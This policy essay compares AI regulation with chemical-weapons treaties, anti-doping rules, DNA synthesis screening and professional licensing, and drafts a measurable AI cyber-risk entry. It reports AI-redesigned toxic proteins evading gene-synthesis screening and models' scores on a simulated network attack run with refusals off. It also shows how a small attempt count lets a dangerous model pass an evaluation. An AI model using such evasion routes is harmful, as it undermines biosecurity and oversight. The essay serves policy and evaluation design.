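The ease of copying AI models is a harder problem. Destroying a tonne of sarin reduces a state's stockpile by a tonne, and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The weights of a model with 2 trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. A developer could delete the weights in front of an inspector and keep another copy, so a quantity limit like the one-tonne rule would not make sense for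 them.

Inspectors could count computers instead. An essay in War on the Rocks considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every AI training run above a certain size. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of power, so they are easier to monitor than biology laboratories, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. But records detailed enough to prove compliance could also expose a company's methods or a country's military work. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

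The size of a training run is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take a quarter of that in two years, and its developer would no longer have to declare it. A limit on sarin doesn't weaken this way, because a kilogram of sarin is as poisonous now as it was in 1997.

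The general purpose criterion would work well for AI when people intend harm. A shared list could forbid anyone to build, adapt or use an AI system to make a chemical weapon, even if no entry covers that system. Much of this is already law, because the convention forbids states to help anyone "in any way" to make such weapons and requires them to apply its prohibitions to their citizens.

Like other catch-all clauses, the criterion is much less useful against the developer of a general tool. The amount of a chemical helps to show what its owner intends, since a hospital has no reason to keep five tonnes of a nerve agent. A chatbot's ability to answer advanced chemistry questions doesn't show intention in the same way, because either an honest company or a criminal one could own such a chatbot.

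Sorting entries by both danger and ordinary use also seems transferable to AI. Planning the release of a nerve agent over a city has almost no peaceful use and could go in a top tier of tasks that no public model may help with. Finding software flaws, which defenders also need to do, could go in a lower tier with vetted access and reporting. Australia Group members promise to consult before approving a sale that another member refused, and a similar promise would suit AI companies. A developer that closed an account over attempts to make a weapon could warn other developers, which would make it harder for the same person to try each model in turn.

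### The OPCW's view and the case against a treaty

The OPCW published a report on AI and the convention in March 2026. According to Sofi's summary of it in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026), AI already helps chemists model molecules, plan how to make them and predict how toxic they are. These tools speed up legitimate research, but the OPCW thinks they could also make it easier to design harmful chemicals. It is consulting companies and academics and wants its members to develop shared norms.

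Sofi's main complaint is that the OPCW can't require an AI company to hand over its safety tests or consult the OPCW before a release. He proposes requiring developers to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. The convention binds states, so the OPCW would probably need its members to impose this duty through national law. That would take far less negotiation than a new treaty, and the United States alone could impose the duty on most of the leading developers.

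Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, argues that calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are unrealistic. He says governments must first see the same threat and agree on the need to act, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. He saw little sign of this in August 2026. He also thinks that every additional participant makes agreement less likely, and that companies should not negotiate as equals with states. Even if talks began, he argues, China might use them to slow the United States. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

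That last concern applies to limits on computation. A treaty threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered no released Chinese model in October, so it would have restrained mainly American companies at first. Negotiators could address this concern by using several measures, as China's draft does, but they would have to agree on each one.

Lewis's claim that China was unwilling to talk has held up less well. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that by October the two governments had made progress on AI safety talks and on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents. Neither has accepted a limit on its models, though, and the War on the Rocks essay concedes that monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint.

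The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly contradicts Lewis on participation. Dozens of states negotiated it in Geneva, and chemical companies advised them and helped test inspections. But the talks took more than a decade, and the United States and the Soviet Union made their own agreement on chemical weapons during that time. A small group may be needed to start an agreement, even if a larger group can complete it.

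Lewis also argues that AI changes little because biological weapons are easy to make but unpredictable to use. The only past uses he mentions are attacks on a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out the Japanese army, which spread plague in China during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The risk that a weapon will infect the attacker's own side may deter a government but is a weaker deterrent for a small group that wants to kill as many people as possible.

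His objections are stronger against a worldwide treaty than against a shared list. The Australia Group has controlled biological equipment for decades without a treaty and without China or Russia as members. A similar group for AI could start with a few governments that already agree, but people in those countries could still download open-weight models from developers in other countries.

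## Lists set with professions and industry

Governments wrote the chemical schedules and the export control lists. In sport, gene synthesis, medicine and law, people from the field write many of the rules, and some of their organisations can bar people who break them. A shared AI list that regulators wrote with professional bodies would resemble these arrangements more than a weapons treaty.

### Who controls the anti-doping list

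The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) publishes a Prohibited List of substances and methods that applies in every Olympic sport and many others. Governments and sports bodies founded it in 1999, a year after French customs officers found a Tour de France team's car full of drugs. At the time, federations and countries had different lists and penalties. According to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms commitment to clean sport at WADA Foundation Board meeting*, the agency's highest governing body is made up of representatives of the sports movement and governments. The two groups have traditionally held equal numbers of seats and paid equal shares of the budget.

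Governments and sports organisations accept the anti-doping rules in different ways. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which replaces the current version on 1 January, explains that most governments can't be parties to a private document. They instead join a UNESCO convention against doping, and the Code only sets out what the sports movement expects of them. The organisations that sign the Code, including the International Olympic Committee, the federation that runs each sport and the national anti-doping agencies, must copy its definitions of violations, rules of proof and penalties into their own rules without substantive change.

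Signatories also can't add provisions that change the effect of these parts of the Code, so it requires more uniformity than most AI proposals, which would set only a minimum. A Kenyan and a Norwegian in the same race need the same rule, because otherwise one would have an unfair advantage. Two AI companies can have different rules without being unfair to anyone, so there is little reason to stop one from being stricter.

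### How a drug gets onto the list

WADA considers a substance or method for the list if it meets any two of three criteria:

- it enhances sport performance or could do so
- it is an actual or potential risk to the athlete's health
- its use violates the "spirit of sport"

WADA consults an expert group on performance and health, but not on the spirit of sport. The Code explains that phrase with values such as honesty, courage, and "fun and joy", so reasonable people could disagree about whether a particular drug violates it. The Code deals with this by making WADA's decisions about the list final. An athlete can't defend herself by arguing that a listed drug is harmless or doesn't work. WADA also lists any drug that can hide another drug from laboratory tests, whether or not it meets the three criteria.

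Meeting two criteria doesn't oblige WADA to ban something. In 2006 it considered banning low-oxygen tents, which athletes sleep in to increase their red blood cells. The tents can improve performance, and WADA's ethics panel thought they violated the spirit of sport, but the agency left them off the list.

Weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Mounjaro are a current borderline case. Al Bayan's *أدوية إنقاص الوزن خارج قائمة حظر المنشطات في 2027* (2026) reports that WADA decided not to ban them for 2027 but will keep monitoring them. Laboratories record how often the drugs turn up, but athletes do not face penalties for using them. A boxer might take one to get into a lower weight class, but he might also lose muscle and feel sick. WADA is still studying whether the effects seen in people with obesity also occur in highly trained athletes. In a survey of more than 100 sports doctors, 12% knew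 of athletes who took the drugs without a medical need. If WADA decides on a ban in September 2027, the ban will start in January 2028.

The World Anti-Doping Code requires WADA to revise the list at least once a year, after asking signatories and governments for comments. WADA published the 2026 list on 24 September 2025, according to UK Anti-Doping's *The 2026 Prohibited List* (2025), and the list took effect on 1 January 2026. Sports federations have agreed in advance that a new list binds them three months after publication, so they don't vote on each change. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to add Novichok agents to their schedules.

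When a list changes quickly, people who don't keep up can break the rules without knowing it. WADA monitored the heart drug meldonium during 2015 and banned it from 1 January 2016. The tennis player Maria Sharapova, who had taken it legally for ten years, tested positive at the Australian Open that month. She said she hadn't read the new list, and served a 15-month ban.

### Drugs that nobody has named

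Chemists can alter a banned steroid slightly and sell the result as a new drug. The Prohibited List therefore bans many classes of drugs together with other substances that have a similar chemical structure or biological effect. It also spells out some common variants. The 2026 version specifies that the ban covers esters of banned steroids, which are modified forms that the body turns back into the steroid, according to IHF's *2026 list of prohibited substances and methods released by WADA* (2025).

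An earlier similarity rule proved useful in 2003, when a coach anonymously sent American anti-doping officials a used syringe containing tetrahydrogestrinone, a steroid designed to escape the existing tests. The drug was not on any list, but the rules covered substances related to listed steroids. Laboratories developed a test and found the drug in stored samples, and the British sprinter Dwain Chambers received a two-year ban.

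Another, broader clause bans any drug that no government health authority has approved for treating people, unless another part of the list already covers it. An athlete who takes an experimental muscle drug breaks the rule even if its structure and effects are unlike those of any known drug. The anti-doping authorities don't have to show that it works or that the athlete meant to cheat.

A similarity clause could work for AI. A rule against helping people make a listed toxin could also cover an altered protein that poisons people in the same way. The clause on unapproved drugs is harder to transfer. Healthy athletes lose almost nothing if they can't take a drug that no doctor may prescribe, whereas AI developers make their living from new models. A rule that forbade every model until an authority approved it would be a licensing system, and it would delay new models.

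### Strict liability and medical exemptions

Under the Code's rule of *strict liability*, an athlete commits a violation if a laboratory finds a banned substance in her sample, even if she took it by accident. For most substances any reported quantity is enough, though a few have a numerical limit. The athlete and officials seal each sample in two bottles, A and B, before the laboratory receives it, and she can insist on an analysis of the second. Her degree of fault affects the punishment. For example, a swimmer who proves that her vitamin pills contained a steroid not listed on the label can get a shorter ban or none.

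Without strict liability, nearly every athlete accused of doping could blame a contaminated supplement, and the authorities would have to prove intent. The same rule would be unreasonable for a general chatbot. A company whose model answers a billion requests a month and fails on one in ten million would commit 100 violations a month, however careful it was. Strict liability would suit an entry on an AI list where the developer fully controls compliance, such as a ban on releasing a model before testing it.

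Athletes with a medical need can apply for a *therapeutic use exemption*. Suppose a runner has attention deficit disorder and takes a stimulant that the list bans during competitions. She sends her medical records to her national agency, or to her sport's federation if she competes internationally. If the federation refuses to recognise an exemption her national agency granted, she or the agency has 21 days to ask WADA to review the decision. The exemption covers a named person and a particular treatment, so other runners still can't use the drug. AI developers could handle dual-use abilities similarly, by having a model answer a vetted vaccine laboratory's questions but refuse the same questions from everyone else.

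### Sanctions against a country or a sport

WADA can also act against signatories that run their anti-doping programmes badly, but it first gives them time to correct the problem. Athletics Africa's *WADA sends notice of non-compliance to Côte d’Ivoire* (2026) describes a typical case. WADA put the country's agency on a watchlist and gave it four more months to carry out its plan. The period ended on 11 January 2026 with the problems unsolved, and WADA sent a formal notice the next day. The agency then had 21 days to dispute it. The Court of Arbitration for Sport decides any dispute, and WADA has to prove its case. If the organisation doesn't reply in time, the Code treats it as having admitted the allegation.

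Penalties can include fines, loss of funding and an outside body taking over the organisation's testing. A country can lose the right to host championships, or its athletes may have to compete without its flag and anthem. In serious cases the court can exclude the athletes, and it can exclude a whole sport from the Olympics if the sport's federation breaks the rules.

Russia has experienced most of these. Reuters' *Doping-Trust in Russian anti-doping system remains 'very limited', WADA chief says* reports that more than 100 Russian athletes missed the 2016 Olympics after an investigation into state-sponsored doping. Those who qualified for the next three Games competed without their flag or anthem. Russia's anti-doping agency was still non-compliant in November 2026, and WADA can't declare it compliant without an audit in Moscow, which the war has made too dangerous.

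The sanctions hurt Russia, but they worked slowly and also affected athletes who hadn't cheated. On 27 November 2026 the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs testing for many sports, announced that the court had sanctioned four Russian rowers on the basis of WADA's investigations and laboratory data. A former director of the Moscow laboratory had exposed the state's scheme ten years earlier.

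WADA's independence also depends on money. Mondaq's *US tensions with WADA continue against an Olympic backdrop* puts the American contribution at about $3.6 million a year, which is 6% of the budget and the most of any country. The United States stopped paying after news reports in 2024 that WADA had accepted China's explanation that contaminated food caused 23 swimmers' positive tests. Russia has not paid its dues either, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026), and WADA has warned that the missing money is putting pressure on research.

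The pressure hasn't given Washington control of WADA. 相 (2026) reports in *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* that WADA's executive committee voted unanimously in September to bar host countries' agencies from choosing which athletes to test at the Olympics. The United States will host the next summer Games, in Los Angeles. WADA could risk disagreeing with the United States because the country pays only 6% of its budget. An AI body that got half its income from two developers would be in a much weaker position to disagree with them.

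### How much doping the tests miss

WADA's laboratories analysed about 257,000 samples in 2022 and reported a banned substance in 0.8% of them. Some of the athletes who gave these positive samples had a medical exemption. WADA's prohibited list would be close to a complete success if this figure were a good guide to doping.

Anonymous surveys suggest otherwise. In *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) questioned more than 2,000 athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. Their method protected athletes who admitted to doping. Each athlete thought of a person whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the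 past year. The researchers saw only the "yes" or "no", not which question it answered.

They could still estimate the total. Suppose 1,000 athletes take part. About a third, or 333, get the birthday question, and half of those, or 167, say yes. If 467 athletes say yes altogether, the other 300 must come from the 667 who got the doping question, so about 45% of that group have doped.

| Event | Positive tests | Survey by Ulrich and colleagues | Second survey method |
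|---|---|---|---|
| World championships, 2011 | 0.5% | 44% | 21% |
| Pan-Arab Games, 2011 | 3.6% | 57% | 11% |

The last column comes from Petróczi and colleagues (2022), who published results from another anonymous method used at the same two events. Their estimates have wide margins of error, and the large differences between the methods suggest that some athletes misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. The 44% figure is therefore imprecise. But even the lower estimates are about 40 times the share of positive tests at the world championships and three times the share at the Pan-Arab Games.

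Part of the gap exists because the surveys asked about a whole year, while a test detects only what is in the body that day. An athlete who takes a drug for ten weeks in winter and clears it from his body in another week has about a one in five chance of failing a single test on a random day (11 ÷ 52). If he knows officials test mainly at championships, his chance of getting caught is close to zero. This is why the Code requires top athletes to tell officials where they will be, and treats three missed tests or failures to report within twelve months as a violation.

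Doping might be more common without the list, so the surveys don't prove that it is useless. The women's world records in shot put and discus from 1987 and 1988 remained unbroken despite decades of better training. Unannounced tests between competitions became common soon after those records were set and probably made heavy steroid use riskier. East Germany's state doping programme also ended at about that time, so testing alone doesn't explain why the records lasted.

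An AI regulator would face the same problem with its own inspection figures. If inspectors found violations in 1% of their checks, the true rate could be 20%, particularly if developers knew when the inspectors were coming.

### DNA companies and their common protocol

Biologists can order genes online by sending a company the DNA sequence they want, and the company makes the DNA and mails it to them. Someone with enough skill could use such orders to assemble a dangerous virus without having a sample of it. In 2009, leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol.

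Under the protocol, a member checks who the customer is and compares the whole sequence with a database of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The database draws on government lists, including the Australia Group's. Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so a trained employee reviews any match and may ask what the customer wants the DNA for. If the answer is unconvincing, the company refuses the order.

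For years, most screening covered only sequences of at least 200 letters, so a customer could order shorter pieces unscreened and join them in the laboratory. A 2024 US government framework called for screening sequences of 50 letters or more by October 2026.

The consortium says that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is a large share for a voluntary agreement, but a terrorist needs only one supplier in the other 20%. Non-members also save money by not reviewing flagged orders. Suppose a company fills 1,000 orders a month at $200 each, its software flags 20 of them, and an expert earning $75 an hour spends two hours on each. The review costs $3,000, or 1.5% of sales. The delays probably cost more, since a researcher whose order for a harmless gene is held up for a week may use a competitor next time. Two non-profit projects now offer free screening software,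 which reduces non-members' advantage but doesn't remove the cost of expert review.

Both members and non-members can miss a disguised order. In an experiment made public in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six sent the DNA. Selling the fragments was legal, and the buyers had no bad intentions, so the experiment is better evidence of how well suppliers screen sequences than of whether a suspicious stranger would have succeeded.

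AI has added another way to get past the database. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes how researchers used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins. They generated more than 70,000 digital variants, many of which probably kept the original function despite having different sequences. Existing screening software missed many of them. The researchers shared the results with the software's makers, who improved it until it caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The improvement in effect adds a similarity clause, like the one for steroids, to a list of named sequences. The industry could make this change without a new law.

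Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. The 2024 US framework applied only to buyers with federal research money, who were to use suppliers that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and national governments would have to approve it. EU laws of this size usually take more than a year to pass and longer to apply, so the EU was never likely to have compulsory screening by the end of 2026.

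The American approach could still be useful for AI, even though officials handled it badly. It pushed DNA suppliers to screen by threatening them with the loss of university customers, and it didn't require the government to inspect any of them.

### What doctors, lawyers and therapists may do with AI

In the licensed professions, one organisation often writes the rules and another enforces them. The American Bar Association, a voluntary society, publishes model rules for lawyers. Each state adopts its own version, usually through its highest court, which can suspend or disbar lawyers who break the rules. Medicine and psychology in the United States work in much the same way, with state boards issuing and withdrawing licences. In Britain, however, the General Medical Council both sets standards for doctors and controls who is on the medical register.

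The bar association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies the existing rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output as closely as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's secrets into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the contract isn't enough. A lawyer who charges by the hour and finishes a document in 15 minutes with AI may bill for those 15 minutes and the time spent checking it, but not for the three hours the work used to take.

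The opinion sets out what a licensed professional remains responsible for and does not ban any product or model. The Federation of State Medical Boards took the same approach in 2024, when it advised that doctors who use AI are accountable for how they respond to its recommendations.

Courts and licensing authorities have punished lawyers for misusing AI. In 2023 a disciplinary judge in Colorado barred Zachariah Crabill from practising for 90 days because he had filed a document citing court decisions invented by ChatGPT and had then blamed an intern. The threat of punishment has not ended the problem. By the end of 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases around the world involving material invented by AI, though many of the people responsible were representing themselves and had no licence to lose. Invented citations are also unusually easy to detect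 because the other side's lawyer will look them up, whereas a lawyer who pastes a client's secrets into a chatbot may never be found out.

A state can turn professional standards into a prohibition that applies to everyone. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law on AI in therapy with support from the state's association of social workers. The table applies the law to some common cases.

| Use in Illinois | Does the law allow it? |
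|---|---|
| A therapist uses AI to schedule appointments | Yes |
| AI transcribes a therapy session | Only with the client's written consent |
| AI drafts a treatment plan | Only if a licensed therapist reviews and approves it |
| A therapist lets a chatbot counsel her clients between sessions | No |
| A company sells the public an "AI therapist" | No |
| A man tells a general chatbot about his divorce | Probably, if the company doesn't offer the chatbot as therapy |

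The state department that licenses therapists enforces the law and can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. A therapist could also put her licence at risk. A large developer has no licence to lose, and one such fine would have little effect on it, although 1,000 violations could cost it $10 million.

The last case in the table is the most common. Many people discuss their mental health with general chatbots not advertised as therapy. The law protects therapists' title and services but doesn't cover most of these conversations. Professional bodies tend to focus restrictions on their own work, partly because that is what they know and partly because it protects their members from competition. Regulators who write a shared list with them would therefore need to include people who represent patients and clients.

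### Why the computing societies have less influence

The people who build AI models also have professional societies with codes of ethics. Under the code that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) revised in 2018, members should avoid harm and take extraordinary care to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), members should put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. Both societies can expel a member who breaks the code.

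A programmer expelled from either society could still work at an AI company, because membership isn't required. She would lose only access to some journals and conference discounts, whereas a disbarred lawyer loses her income.

The wording may also have little effect without a sanction. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study in which 63 students and 105 professional developers responded to eleven short stories about ethical problems at work. It found no difference between the decisions of participants who were told to consider the ACM code and those who were not. The participants were answering a questionnaire, so the code might do more for an engineer who wants to cite it when refusing her manager's order.

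Licensing software engineers has little support in the industry. Texas began licensing them in 1998, and the ACM opposed this the following year, partly because it thought nobody knew enough to guarantee that software was safe. American licensing boards later created a national examination, but abandoned it after only 81 people took it between 2013 and 2018. Few engineers wanted a licence that no employer required. Many American states also let engineers work for a manufacturer without one, and an AI developer could claim the same exemption.

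### The powers a professional body needs

The most important power is control over something that people can't easily do without. WADA has it because athletes can't enter the Olympics any other way, and a state medical board has it because practising without a licence is a crime. The DNA consortium lacks it because an expelled member could go on selling genes. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme have raised the concern that an association without this power may attract companies that want a good reputation with little effort.

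Exclusion deters people only if the body imposing it can find out what they do. Anti-doping officials can arrive at an athlete's home and demand a urine sample, but they still seem to miss most doping. Licensing boards rely mainly on complaints, which works when a patient or an opposing lawyer notices the mistake. A body that wanted to police AI developers would need access to their models, test results and records, which none of the professional societies has now.

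The body enforcing a list must also be able to act against organisations. A medical board can suspend a doctor who lets a chatbot choose a patient's medicine. The decision to release a dangerous model, however, may involve hundreds of a developer's employees, and suspending a few engineers might punish people who objected to it. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) can sanction national agencies and federations, which makes it a better model here than the licensing of lawyers. But WADA has that power because those organisations want to take part in the Olympics. AI developers have no equivalent event, so governments would have to create the pressure by controlling access to their markets or to public contracts.

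Existing professional bodies are much better suited to setting lists for deployers than for developers. They know what goes wrong in a clinic or a courtroom, they already handle complaints, and their members can lose their licences. They could write a useful list of prohibited practices within a year or two. They know less about how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and they can't discipline criminals who want that help but don't belong to a profession.

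Professional bodies can still influence developers through their members' purchases. Suppose medical boards told doctors to use only AI tools whose developers had passed an independent test for dangerous advice. A company that earns 60% of its revenue from hospitals would almost certainly take the test. A general chatbot company that earns 2% from them might give up its hospital sales instead. The rule would then protect patients in the clinic but not the much larger number of people who ask that company's chatbot for medical advice at home.

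## Writing an entry that can be tested and updated

No matter who writes a shared list, two assessors who apply it separately to the same model must reach the same verdict. The entry "No AI that enables serious cyberattacks" would fail this test. Suppose a chatbot writes convincing scam emails but can't break into a computer. Two assessors could both apply the entry correctly and still disagree. One might find a breach because criminals steal billions of dollars with such emails, while the other might find none because criminals wrote scam emails long before AI.

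### The parts of an entry

A usable entry needs an object, a threshold, a measurement procedure, release conditions, exceptions and a review date. The table shows the vague entry rewritten with all six. The threshold and most of the procedure come from Anterola and colleagues, and the other parts are invented.

| Part | What it settles | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Object | What the entry is about | A model's ability to attack a company's network from start to finish without human help |
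| Threshold | How much is too much | The model completes the whole attack at least once |
| Measurement procedure | How assessors find out | An outside laboratory gives the model ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack, with its refusals switched off, the same tools for every model and 100 million tokens per attempt |
| Release conditions | What the developer may still do | Internal use, and sales to vetted customers if an audit shows that the vetting works. No public access and no open weights |
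| Exceptions | Who may depart from the rule | National cyber defence agencies may use the model before the audit is finished |
| Review date | When the entry has to change or lapse | After six months |

Under this draft, the assessors would at least agree with each other, since both would clear the chatbot that writes scam emails. That may be the wrong result, because scams do a lot of damage, so the drafters could add a separate entry on scams.

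The draft is still vague about when a developer's vetting "works". Two auditors could disagree unless the entry specifies how many criminals the vetting has to keep out.

### How well vetting has to work

Anterola and colleagues look for that number by applying their expected-harm formula (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, minus the harm without AI) to ten kinds of cyberattack, measuring harm in dollars. They then apply a multiplier for how the developer releases the model.

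In one example, criminals use ransomware to lock a large company's files and demand payment. Without AI, the team assumes 50,000 attempts a year, a success rate of 50% and $4 million of harm per success, for a total of $100 billion a year. It then assumes that AI leads to 5,000 extra attempts and that 60% of them succeed. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

The $12 billion estimate leaves out any help that AI gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the total harm would be 55,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $132 billion. Subtracting the original $100 billion leaves $32 billion in added harm.

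If anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the ten kinds of attack add up to $67.9 billion a year. The next table shows how the total changes with the release conditions.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
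| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Where the table gives a range, the multiplier depends on the attacker. A small-time scammer rarely passes an identity check, but government hackers can set up a company that looks like an honest customer.

To stay below the team's benchmark of $1 billion in added harm a year, a developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release. That percentage depends entirely on the estimate of added harm under public release, which would have to be about $67 billion a year ($1 billion ÷ 0.015).

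The $67 billion is calculated, not measured. The calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That uncertainty alone means the 1.5% could be anywhere from 0.7% to 7%. The team then divided the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack so that the parts would add up, and chose the release multipliers without a source. It describes these inputs as its own assumptions. For ransomware attacks on large companies, it took the 60% success rate from the simulated attack. When it instead multiplied the estimated chances for each step of such an attack, it got 8.4%.

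The benchmark is also a poor match because it comes from a Californian law about $1 billion of damage in a single incident, whereas the team adds up a year of mostly small crimes. A hundred thousand account thefts of $10,000 each would reach $1 billion without any catastrophe.

The estimate also leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. When the team assumed that defensive AI cancels all the added harm from scams, common malware and similar attacks, $18 billion of the $67.9 billion total remained. But defensive AI could also reduce existing cybercrime, and preventing 14% of that $500 billion in harm would outweigh the whole $67.9 billion.

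It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that public access to such a model would help criminals do more than $1 billion of extra damage, since this would be false only if the estimate were almost 70 times too high. The 1.5% figure isn't ready for use in an audit. By the team's multipliers, about 0.5% of the harm would still occur if the model were sold only to vetted customers. If criminals stole enough customer accounts to raise that to 2%, the added harm would be about $1.4 billion and the model would fail.

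Other attempts to model AI risk have similar problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most risk models treat their estimates as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting for this is laborious, because ten estimates form 45 pairs that might be related. Many risk models also cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so they give a lower limit on the risk, but a threshold needs an upper limit. And since the catastrophes haven't happened, nobody can check the predictions against them.

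The workshop participants still saw a use for rough models. Two models' estimates of total harm may differ by billions of dollars, yet both may show the same safeguard preventing the most harm. Drafters could use such estimates to decide which abilities deserve an entry, then base the threshold on something assessors can observe.

### The 32-step attack

Under the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model needs extra safeguards if it completes a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. They say this rule would stand even if their dollar figures changed.

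| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

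The team wanted a test that the best models had not yet mastered, that outsiders could confirm, and that resembled the real danger. It rejected Cybench, a well-known set of hacking puzzles, because leading models already solved about 93% of them, and a test that every new model passes can't separate dangerous models from safe ones.

The team also considered a threshold such as a 5% success rate but preferred "at least once", because someone would have to defend 5% against people who wanted 3% or 10%. The results for Mythos Preview support this choice. Britain's AI Security Institute first reported three completions in ten attempts and later six. These results fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold, but both meet "at least once".

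That is only weak evidence that assessors can agree about this entry, because the same institute ran both evaluations. No independent laboratory had repeated the test by the time the proposal appeared in July.

The entry has to set a token budget, because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens in earlier tests improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The result applies only up to that budget, so a criminal gang that can afford a billion tokens may succeed with a model that failed every attempt at 100 million.

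A simulated attack also can't show how much damage criminals would do. Jackson and colleagues regard such tests as evidence that an ability exists, not of how likely or harmful its use would be. That evidence is enough for an entry on a capability, as long as nobody reads a pass as proof that the model is harmless.

Two models had already passed the threshold by April, so the team proposes higher thresholds for finding unknown software flaws and for breaking into well-defended targets. One group of AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The entry would therefore need revising almost as soon as it took effect.

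### What ten attempts can show

Anterola and colleagues base their threshold on the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the number of successes in a test to calculate the range of true success rates that could reasonably have produced that result. They propose that a model needs extra safeguards if the lower end of this range is above zero.

Requiring the 95% range for a model's success rate to start above zero is the same as requiring "at least one completion", though it sounds more demanding. A model with a true success rate of zero can never succeed, so a single success rules zero out. The usual 95% range starts at 0.25% after one success in ten attempts, and at 0.0025% after one in a thousand. Drafters could therefore leave out the statistics and write "at least one completion".

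The statistics do matter for a model that never succeeds. After ten failures in ten attempts, the range for its success rate runs from zero to about 31%. A model that succeeds 31% of the time has a 0.69¹⁰, or roughly 2.5%, chance of failing ten times in a row, and 2.5% is the method's cutoff for ruling out a rate. The team lists the success rates of the 2025 and 2026 models without completions as below 5%, but ten or fifteen failures can't establish that. For Claude Opus 4.5, which had no completions in 15 attempts, the range extends to about 22%.

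The table shows how often a dangerous model would escape the threshold by chance.

| True success rate | Missed in 10 attempts | Missed in 30 attempts | Missed in 72 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 49% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost never |

A model with a 5% success rate is dangerous when a criminal can try as often as he likes. With 20 attempts, he would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Yet the model would pass the ten-attempt test more than half the time.

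The draft entry should therefore require 72 attempts, the smallest number for which the upper end of the range falls below 5% if every attempt fails. If tokens cost $10 per million, each attempt would cost $1,000 and the whole test $72,000. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can easily afford this.

The developer must not choose the number of attempts. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and about a 52% chance in 72 attempts. If developers could choose the number, the most careful one would test the most and face the most restrictions. Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the laboratory to fix the number in advance.

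### Why biology has no number

The same team tried its method on biological weapons and decided not to propose a threshold. The three companies' wording is similar enough at the lower level, where all describe help for people with limited expertise or resources. But sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the harm. For cyberattacks, the team could at least start from estimates of how many attacks happen and what they cost.

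There is also no equivalent of the 32-step attack. An attacker would have to complete several stages, from planning to avoiding detection, but most tests cover only those that depend on knowledge. In one test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. These scores show that the models know a great deal, but not that a novice using one could do the physical work.

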